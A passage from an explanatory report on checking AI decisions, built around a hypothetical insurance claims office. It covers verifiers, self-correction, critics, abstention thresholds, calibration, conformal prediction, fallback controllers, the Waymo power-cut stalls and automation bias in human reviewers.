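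This limits what an organisation can gain by passing doubtful cases from a cheap judge to an expensive one. When Jev judged first and the inexpensive language models second, the combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose which cases to pass on. Each vendor's more expensive model repeated the same errors. Combining judges still saved money because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

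Some of these shared errors may be differences of opinion. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch say this could reflect unwritten rating conventions. In the essay set, nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the study rounded them up, which would make any judge look too strict. Whatever the cause, adding another judge of the same kind would not bring the scores closer to those of an organisation's own staff.

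A judge from a different model family may help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that judges tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family. Models also accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their outputs were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a judge from another family. But Li and Hai's one-word votes showed no clear family effect, so a judge from a different vendor is not guaranteed to help.

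A strong model may also miss its own errors because strong models make subtle ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check individual steps in difficult mathematical proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But all three models spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the stronger models. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, has a design that can separate the two explanations. Every model judges every model's wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the analysis adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each model's errors are. An organisation choosing a judge could run the same comparison on its own past mistakes.

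### The claims office adds a verifier

Suppose the office adds a verifier that checks the model's decisions before they are committed. It stops 18 of the 20 random errors but only 6 of the 30 repeatable ones, because it shares many of the model's misconceptions. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of correct decisions.

| Decisions on an average day | Total | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
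| Random errors | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Repeatable errors | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 71.5 | 928.5 |

With the verifier, the office refers about 72 claims a day for review, of which one in three is wrong, and misses 26 errors. Running every claim three times and referring any disagreement takes 48 reviews and misses 31 errors. The verifier therefore removes 5 more errors but requires 24 more reviews, assuming the reviewers always decide correctly.

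A supplier who tested this verifier only on random errors would advertise that it catches 90 percent of errors, but it catches 48 percent at the office.

Of the 26 errors that get through, 24 are repeatable, so a stricter version of the same verifier would probably raise more false alarms without stopping many of these errors. A check with a different standard could do better. Suppose 10 of the 24 are refusals in which the model cites an exclusion for burst pipes that the policy does not contain. A program that looks up every cited exclusion in the policy would stop all 10, every day, without assessing the claim itself.

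### When a model reviews its own answer

The check that needs the fewest resources is to have the model review its own decision. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information. If the model keeps its answer, that is little evidence that the answer is correct. Studies from 2023 onwards found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way, and the newer results are mixed.

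Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The outcome depends on how many wrong answers the model repairs and how many right ones it spoils. If initial accuracy is $A$, the recovery rate $R$ is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate $H$ is the share of right answers that become wrong, then accuracy changes by

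$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

Revising an accurate model's answers can add errors, because most of the answers are already right. One reasoning model corrected 48.1 percent of its wrong answers to the mathematics problems and changed 4.2 percent of its right ones to wrong. Because it started at about 80 percent accuracy, it gained 6.5 percentage points. At the same rates, the claims office's model would correct 24 of its 50 errors but change 40 of its 950 right decisions to wrong, increasing its errors from 50 to 66.

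The wording of a request to reconsider an answer also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests to reconsider their reading-comprehension answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request. Requests that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report better results from five models, including two versions of Gemini Pro that shared one place in the comparison. Averaged across models, revision improved scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values to satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on it, on average, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1 percent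 of cases, compared with up to 13.25 percent on benchmarks of general reasoning and expert knowledge.

This suggests that self-review works best when it resembles a rule check. In those cases a program could often do the checking instead, and it would not skip lines in a long list. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

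One problem with self-review is that models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that this "blind spot" was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 percent for 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. An office could get a similar benefit by presenting a decision to the model in a new conversation as somebody else's work, though this would help with slips and not with misjudgements.

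### How a good critic can do harm

Some systems use a critic, a second model that watches an agent work and interrupts before the final decision if it predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if the critic compared a random step from a failed run with one from a successful run, it would give the failed run the higher risk 94 percent of the time.

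The critic was then allowed to interrupt three agents. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and in the other, the action stood but the agent received a warning. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64 percent of the time without the critic and at most 38.5 percent with it, a loss of about 26 percentage points. GLM-4.7 lost nothing in the best version, and Qwen-3-8B lost about 2 points.

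Nearly all the damage came from interruptions at the first two steps, on tasks where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. When the software undid a correct first action, the agent often abandoned the right answer and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interruptions, and the agent rarely recovered.

Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57 percent of tasks without interruption, 51 percent with the critic and 49 percent when the software interrupted just as often but at random. So most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Running each agent twice to completion and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11.

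The arithmetic is the same as for self-correction. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without interruption, $r$ the share of those failures that interruption rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. Interruption helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues propose running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. The operator runs each task with and without interruption, counts the failures that interruption rescues and the successes it spoils, and turns the critic on only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even threshold by a safe margin. They also advise against interrupting in the first two steps. In their own pilot, on simulated household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the tasks. Interruption rescued 12 percent of the failures and spoiled 56 percent of the successes, which put the threshold at 82 percent. The pilot therefore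 predicted a small benefit, and the full test of 202 tasks found a gain of 2.8 points.

At that failure rate, a single pass through the pilot's fifty tasks contains only five or six successes, so the 56 percent figure is very rough. The claims office would have too few errors instead. Its model is wrong on 5 percent of claims, so fifty ordinary claims would contain two or three errors, too few to measure how often interruption corrects them. Interruption would reduce errors overall only if the share of wrong decisions it corrected were more than 19 times the share of right decisions it spoiled. The office could assemble 100 past claims that the model decided wrongly and several hundred that it decided rightly, and measure each share on its own group.

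A verifier that acts only when a decision is about to take effect avoids most of the risk of replacing a right decision with a wrong one, because referring a right decision to a person delays it without changing it. The risk returns if the office sends the verifier's objection back to the model and accepts whatever it produces next. Keeping the original decision in the file lets the person who settles the claim see both versions.

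## Declining to decide and falling back

The claims office's verifier stops about 72 decisions a day and leaves them to a person. A model can also abstain, which means referring a case to someone or something else instead of deciding it.

A model can have low confidence in a decision without abstaining. If it is only 55 percent confident that refusing a claim is right, it can still refuse the claim, and the claimant can appeal that decision. Abstaining leaves the claim open, so an office that records both abstentions and refused claims as "not paid" can't tell which claims still need a decision. A model may also decline a task because its developer forbids it, whether or not the model knows the answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for particular words from well-known books, and most of the refusals to answer concerned copyright.

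### When to refer a case

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The system should decline when its probability of error exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same fixed cost. But a person who receives a referred claim can also get it wrong, so the office has to count those mistakes too. Let $e$ be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, $r$ the probability that the reviewer's decision is wrong, $c$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of a mistake. Deciding automatically has an expected cost of $eL$, and referring the claim has an expected cost of $c + rL$. Referral is cheaper when $eL > c + rL$, or

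$$e > r + \frac{c}{L}$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the same rule for a model that can pass a case to a second model.

Suppose a review costs 20 dollars, a mistake costs 400 dollars and the reviewer errs 10 percent of the time. The threshold is $0.10 + 20/400$, or 15 percent. If the model has a 12 percent chance of error on a claim, its decision costs 48 dollars on average, while the reviewer's decision costs 60 dollars, including the review fee. At 25 percent, the model's decision costs 100 dollars on average and the reviewer's still costs 60.

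The threshold falls to 10.5 percent for a 4,000-dollar mistake and rises to 60 percent for a 40-dollar mistake. At 60 percent, the office should never refer the claim, because a system that picks the likelier of two options has at most a 50 percent chance of error. The reviewer's error rate can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed rate with one that depends on the case and the time. If a tired reviewer errs 18 percent of the time, the threshold for a 400-dollar mistake becomes 23 percent.

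The rule needs a probability of error for each claim, but the office starts with only an average. If the office assumes a 5 percent risk for every claim, it will refer none of them. The table shows what better information would be worth, ignoring the cost of running the model.

| What the office refers | Claims referred per day | Errors left | Daily cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 20,000 |
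| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 60,000 |
| Claims on which three runs disagree | 48 | 36 | 15,200 |
| All 130 claims that the model can get wrong | 130 | 13 | 7,800 |

Referring everything is the worst policy because this reviewer makes twice as many mistakes as the model.

### Calibration and ranking

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80 percent of the decisions to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent. If a model was right on 95 percent of the office's claims and assigned 95 percent to every one, it would be calibrated, but its probabilities would not help the office choose which claims to refer. To be useful for that choice, the model must also rank its decisions, giving lower probabilities to wrong ones than to right ones.

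A model can also be badly calibrated but still rank problems well by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 as unsuitable. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 percent, but it settled only 9, or 10.3 percent. It succeeded on 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is random guessing. Nine successes are few, and some of them relied on the same argument, so the ranking may be less reliable than that figure suggests.

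An office with time to review 50 claims a day can take the 50 most doubtful, so it only needs the model to rank the claims well. It needs calibrated probabilities to apply the 15 percent threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of decision. The office could also compare the model's past probabilities with the results and adjust new ones accordingly. If decisions marked "90 percent" were right 70 percent of the time, it would treat the next such decision as having a 30 percent risk of error.

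### Do language models know when they are wrong?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

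Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25 percent each time. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this. For example, one that is right half the time and always states 50 percent scores 0.25. That is the highest expected score for a calibrated model, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was clearly overconfident.

Wrong answers are hard to filter out when models report high confidence in them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies reported confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in 72 percent of their wrong answers, so sending every answer below 80 to a person would have missed most of the errors. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining.

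On some tasks, a model's more confident answers can be less accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a text. Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok made more mistakes when they were more confident, so referring their least confident answers would have sent reviewers the more accurate ones. This was one unusual task, but it shows why an office should check how confidence relates to accuracy on its own cases.

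Reasoning at length improves a model's answers but seems to make it worse at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that lacked information, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24 percent on average. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) found the same pattern in newer models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Switching GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning from off to high raised the share of answerable questions it got right from 61.3 to 76.6 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 78.5 to 62.5 percent.

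Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable cases are and how much harm each error does. If one claim file in twenty lacked essential information, the same changes would produce about 18 more correct decisions for each additional file the model decided when it should have declined.

A single confidence score may not detect such files. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, distinguished between answering an answerable question wrongly and answering a question that has no answer. In five small open models, confidence was fairly good at identifying wrong answers but poor at identifying unanswerable questions (AUROC 0.54 to 0.67). Wagner identified unanswerable questions far better from the models' internal activity (0.97 to 0.99), but much of that accuracy came from differences in wording, since a simple program that saw only the question's words reached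 0.87. On real users' questions with false premises, readings of the internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.78, while confidence was close to chance.

For the claims office, this means asking whether each file contains enough to decide the claim and, if so, how likely the decision is to be right. With loose limits on both kinds of error, Wagner's 8-billion-parameter model kept 75 percent of its correct answers when it used two thresholds, compared with 31 percent when it used one.

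### Coverage, accuracy and conformal prediction

Any system that abstains trades coverage against risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. If the office runs each claim three times and refers disagreements, it has 95.2 percent coverage and 3.2 percent risk. If it could identify and refer all 130 doubtful claims, it would have 87 percent coverage and no risk. A supplier can make almost any system look accurate by letting it decide only the easiest cases, so a fair comparison uses the same coverage for every system.

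Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, even when the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose the office wants 90 percent. It takes 99 past claims with known answers and scores each one by how poorly the right answer fitted the model's output, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new claim, the office keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If only "pay" remains, it pays. If both answers remain, or neither does, it refers the claim.

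The method assumes that the old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so the right answer makes the cutoff at least 90 percent of the time. In symbols, if $C(X)$ is the set for a new case $X$ with right answer $Y$, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses,

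$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the office refers. Suppose 20 claims in 100 get the set "pay or refuse", which can't be wrong, and the other 80 each get a single answer. All 10 misses then fall among those 80, so 12.5 percent of the automatic decisions are wrong.

High overall coverage, which in conformal prediction means the share of sets that contain the right answer, can also hide low coverage for one group. If the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of 900 ordinary claims and 45 percent of 100 unusual ones, overall coverage is 90 percent. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where high coverage for the majority offset low coverage for high-risk patients. Its corrections restored the target coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which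 had fewer than 20 patients in the calibration data. An office also cannot demand the guarantee for each individual claim. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can offer this in general without further assumptions about the data.

If new cases differ from the old ones, even the average guarantee fails. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to a different group of pancreatic cancer patients. The target was 95 percent coverage, but no method exceeded about 85 percent. Coverage fell much further in *The dashboard says "perfect"*, which trained network attack detectors on one year's data and tested them on another's. The main model's coverage dropped from 90 percent to between 15 and 38 percent.

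The same model began abstaining on 42 to 85 percent of cases. An operator could notice that change without knowing any right answers, so the abstention rate is a useful warning sign. But the operator couldn't tell from it whether the remaining decisions were safe. Those decisions were 98 percent accurate when the model moved from 2017 data to 2018 data, and 42 percent accurate when it moved from 2018 data to 2017 data.

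### Job interviews with too little evidence

An applicant who never mentions testing their code may still be able to test it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) treats insufficient evidence and an unstable decision as separate grounds for deferring a recommendation.

In Alsayed's system, a language model assesses an interview answer against three criteria and supports each finding with a quotation. Software then checks whether the quotation appears in the answer. The system advances the applicant only if there is positive evidence on all three criteria, rejects the applicant if there is negative evidence on any, and otherwise defers. In a stability test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote each answer in three styles. When a separate annotation marked the three versions as equivalent, the system kept its decisions only if they were the same for all three.

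| Method (216 test answers) | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 71.3 percent | 3 of 154 |
| Evidence required | 92.6 percent | 9 of 200 |
| Evidence and quotation check | 90.3 percent | 8 of 195 |
| Evidence, quotation check and stability | 85.2 percent | 7 of 184 |

In the final test, the stability requirement held back 11 more decisions, of which 1 (9 percent) had disagreed with the reference. In an earlier round it had held back 26, of which 11 (42 percent) had disagreed. By the referral rule's 15 percent threshold, the deferrals were worthwhile in the earlier round but not in the final test.

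All 10 unnecessary deferrals came from groups in which two versions got "advance" and the third got "defer". Deferring only when versions got opposite decisions would have avoided all 10. An employer would also have to generate the rewordings, because a real applicant gives each answer once.

The experiment provides little evidence about hiring, because all the answers were synthetic and the reference decisions came mostly from AI annotations by the same model family that wrote the answers. Its distinction is still useful for choosing a response. The interviewer can ask another question when evidence is missing, but if the decision changes with the wording, the answer may already contain enough evidence, and another assessor should read it.

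### A simple controller in reserve

Abstention works if someone else has time to decide the case. A moving machine may need a response within a second, so its designers give it a fallback, a simpler behaviour it switches to when its main decision maker becomes unreliable.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, is a standard design for falling back to a simpler controller. A complex controller normally operates the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state, and a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly takes over if the machine gets too close to an unsafe state. The general approach, called runtime assurance, lets engineers use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller.

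The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still recover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the car can travel 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking if an obstacle is less than 50 metres away.

Like any verifier, a monitor protects only against the errors it checks for. In the claims office, a monitor could hold any payment above the policy limit and pass the claim to a short program that pays only undisputed amounts, but the monitor would not detect a wrong refusal.

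A fallback can stop the system safely or keep it operating. The Gothenburg railways could stop, because a stationary train is normally safe, but an Airbus A310 can't stop in mid-air, so its crew needed backup procedures. Continuing is harder to design for, because it requires a trustworthy backup to take over.

### When waiting does harm

Stopping is a safe default only if it does little harm. If a benefits office neither pays nor refuses a claim for help with rent, the tenant has no more money than after a refusal, and may have no decision to appeal. The office could pay provisionally, but it might have to recover the money from someone who has already spent it.

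In medicine, the better default for an uncertain case depends on the treatment, so a hospital that used one default for every case would get some wrong. Delaying antibiotics for a patient with suspected sepsis can be fatal, while postponing a routine knee operation by a day usually does little harm.

The referral rule can count the harm of waiting as part of the cost of review. If a delay costs the claimant 40 dollars and the review costs 20, the referral threshold for a 400-dollar mistake rises from 15 to 25 percent. The organisation still has to choose what happens to a referred case while it awaits review.

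### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and had its cars pull over.

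The consequences were more serious than Waymo's account suggests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for at least two minutes, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

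A stationary car in a traffic lane is a poor safe default. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes pausing in an active lane from reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state that keeps the risk of a crash low. He speculates that poor management of the queue made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

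Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. It did not disclose how long requests took, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose all 70 operators serve 1,500 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. The operators can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, they receive 25 requests a minute and cars rarely wait long. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving, it gets an answer only once every 10.7 minutes on average and spends more than half its time stopped.

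Staffing for the average number of referrals assumes that cases become doubtful independently. The power cut made many cars uncertain at once, much as one misleading document can make several models wrong together. The growing queue also made each referral take longer, so by the referral rule the cars should have asked for help less often. Waymo acknowledged that it had designed the confirmation checks for its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. Its product director said the company can now notify the whole fleet of an outage so that cars need not ask at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This shortens the queue but removes a check in unusual conditions, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark signals well without confirmation.

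A storm could do the same to the claims office. If 2,000 claims arrived with a kind of damage the model had rarely encountered, and it abstained on half of them, reviewers who together handle 72 claims a day would need two weeks to clear the backlog. The office could reduce the harm from the delay by first reviewing claims from people without heating or water and by making provisional payments on small claims.

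## Human review as a check

The claims office hands a case to a person when a model abstains or a verifier stops the model's decision. That person is also a verifier and can make both kinds of error, false acceptances and false alarms, which the office can measure.

On an average day the automated verifier stops about 72 decisions, 24 of them wrong. If the reviewer corrects 75 percent of the wrong decisions and changes 3 percent of the right ones to wrong, six errors remain and the reviewer adds one or two. The verifier also passes 26 errors, so about 33 take effect.

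Showing the same reviewer more claims would make things worse:

| Claims the reviewer sees | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The 72 that the verifier stops | 18 | 1.4 | 33 |
| All 1,000 | 37.5 | 28.5 | 41 |

Only 2.8 percent of the decisions that the verifier passes are wrong. If the reviewer checked all the passed decisions, they would correct about 20 errors but change about 27 right decisions to wrong ones. By the break-even formula for critics, this reviewer reduces errors only in a group of claims where more than 3.8 percent of the decisions are wrong ($0.03/0.78$).

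### Approving, judging and overruling

"Human review" can mean several things. A reviewer who approves an output reads the model's decision, such as "refuse", perhaps with its reasons, and confirms it or objects. A reviewer who judges independently decides the case before seeing the model's decision, then compares the two. If a reviewer has authority to overrule, their decision replaces the model's before the commit.

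Independent judgment and the authority to change a decision don't always go together. A manager may have authority over every refusal but never open a file. An outside doctor who rereads old scans for a study judges independently but can't change any patient's treatment.

An approval rate doesn't show how carefully someone reviews. If the office's reviewer confirms 97 percent of decisions, the model may be very accurate, or the reviewer may not be checking them. The office can tell the difference only by giving the reviewer cases whose right answers it already knows.

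### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might confirm a refusal based on an exclusion that isn't in the policy in front of them. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a reviewer might pay an invoice twice because no warning appeared.

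*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. Parasuraman and Manzey explain the problem by how people allocate attention. People rarely find errors when they check a system that is nearly always right, so those with other work to do check it less.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In 2005 a team led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

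Some of this is sound reasoning rather than inattention. A warning sign, such as an odd date on a report, might appear in 60 percent of wrongly decided files and 5 percent of rightly decided ones. Finding it would then multiply the odds of an error by 12. Among the 72 stopped claims, where a third of the decisions are wrong, the sign raises the probability of an error to about 86 percent. Among all 1,000 claims, where 5 percent are wrong, it raises the probability to only 39 percent, so a careful reviewer with no other evidence would still approve.

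### When professionals see wrong advice

The clearest recent test of human review is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

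Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given wrong advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the average difference across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had unaltered advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and only about 70 percent of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

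An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent and the most experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. No AI was involved and the researchers chose the errors, so the figures measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

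If people answer before seeing an AI's verdict, researchers can count how many change their minds afterward. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that led to it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

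*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The displayed AI prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting it did harm in 12 of those 120, or one in ten. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all observations, which is the most reassuring figure for human review, but it is that low partly because the model was rarely wrong. A hospital with a less accurate model would see more harm even if its pathologists were equally careful.

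People also differ in how readily they defer. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. The same paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement. An office therefore can't assume that its reviewers will have the same false acceptance rate as the people in someone else's experiment.

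### Remedies

A common proposal is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the model's output. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, while those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

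This result doesn't show which order is safer. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so seeing its answer early was mostly an advantage, and the researchers did not plant errors to test what happens when the AI is wrong. The design in which physicians answered first also had a flaw. When the model received the physician's answer with the case, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model went first. Software that asks a model for a second opinion should therefore not include the physician's answer in the model's input.

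Showing reviewers the evidence for a model's advice helps when the advice is right but can do harm when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its cited sources and decided whether to revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

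Chanda and colleagues then examined the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. Still, citations that seem to support a wrong answer are a realistic danger, since models often attach genuine quotations that support only part of a claim. Visual explanations may not solve the problem either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), such explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice.

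A warning about the particular case worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating averaged from three models of different families, shown as a number with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights also depend on other models detecting the error, which may be easier when the error is planted than when it is one the models share.

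Another approach is to mix test errors into real work. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and identifies them to the screener afterwards. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. None of the medical trials above tested whether test errors make reviewers more careful over months of work.

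Seeding is more clearly useful for measurement. If the office slips five old, wrongly decided claims into each day's pile, it will have 100 results after 20 working days. A reviewer who catches 75 of them has a true catch rate of roughly 66 to 83 percent. The seeded claims should include repeatable errors, since those make up most of what the verifier misses, and the software must prevent decisions on seeded claims from taking effect.

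The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement, which stayed at about 7 percent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. A cap on daily reviews is still sensible when each review takes a known amount of work, but the experiments don't show where to set it.

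### The MASAI mammography trial

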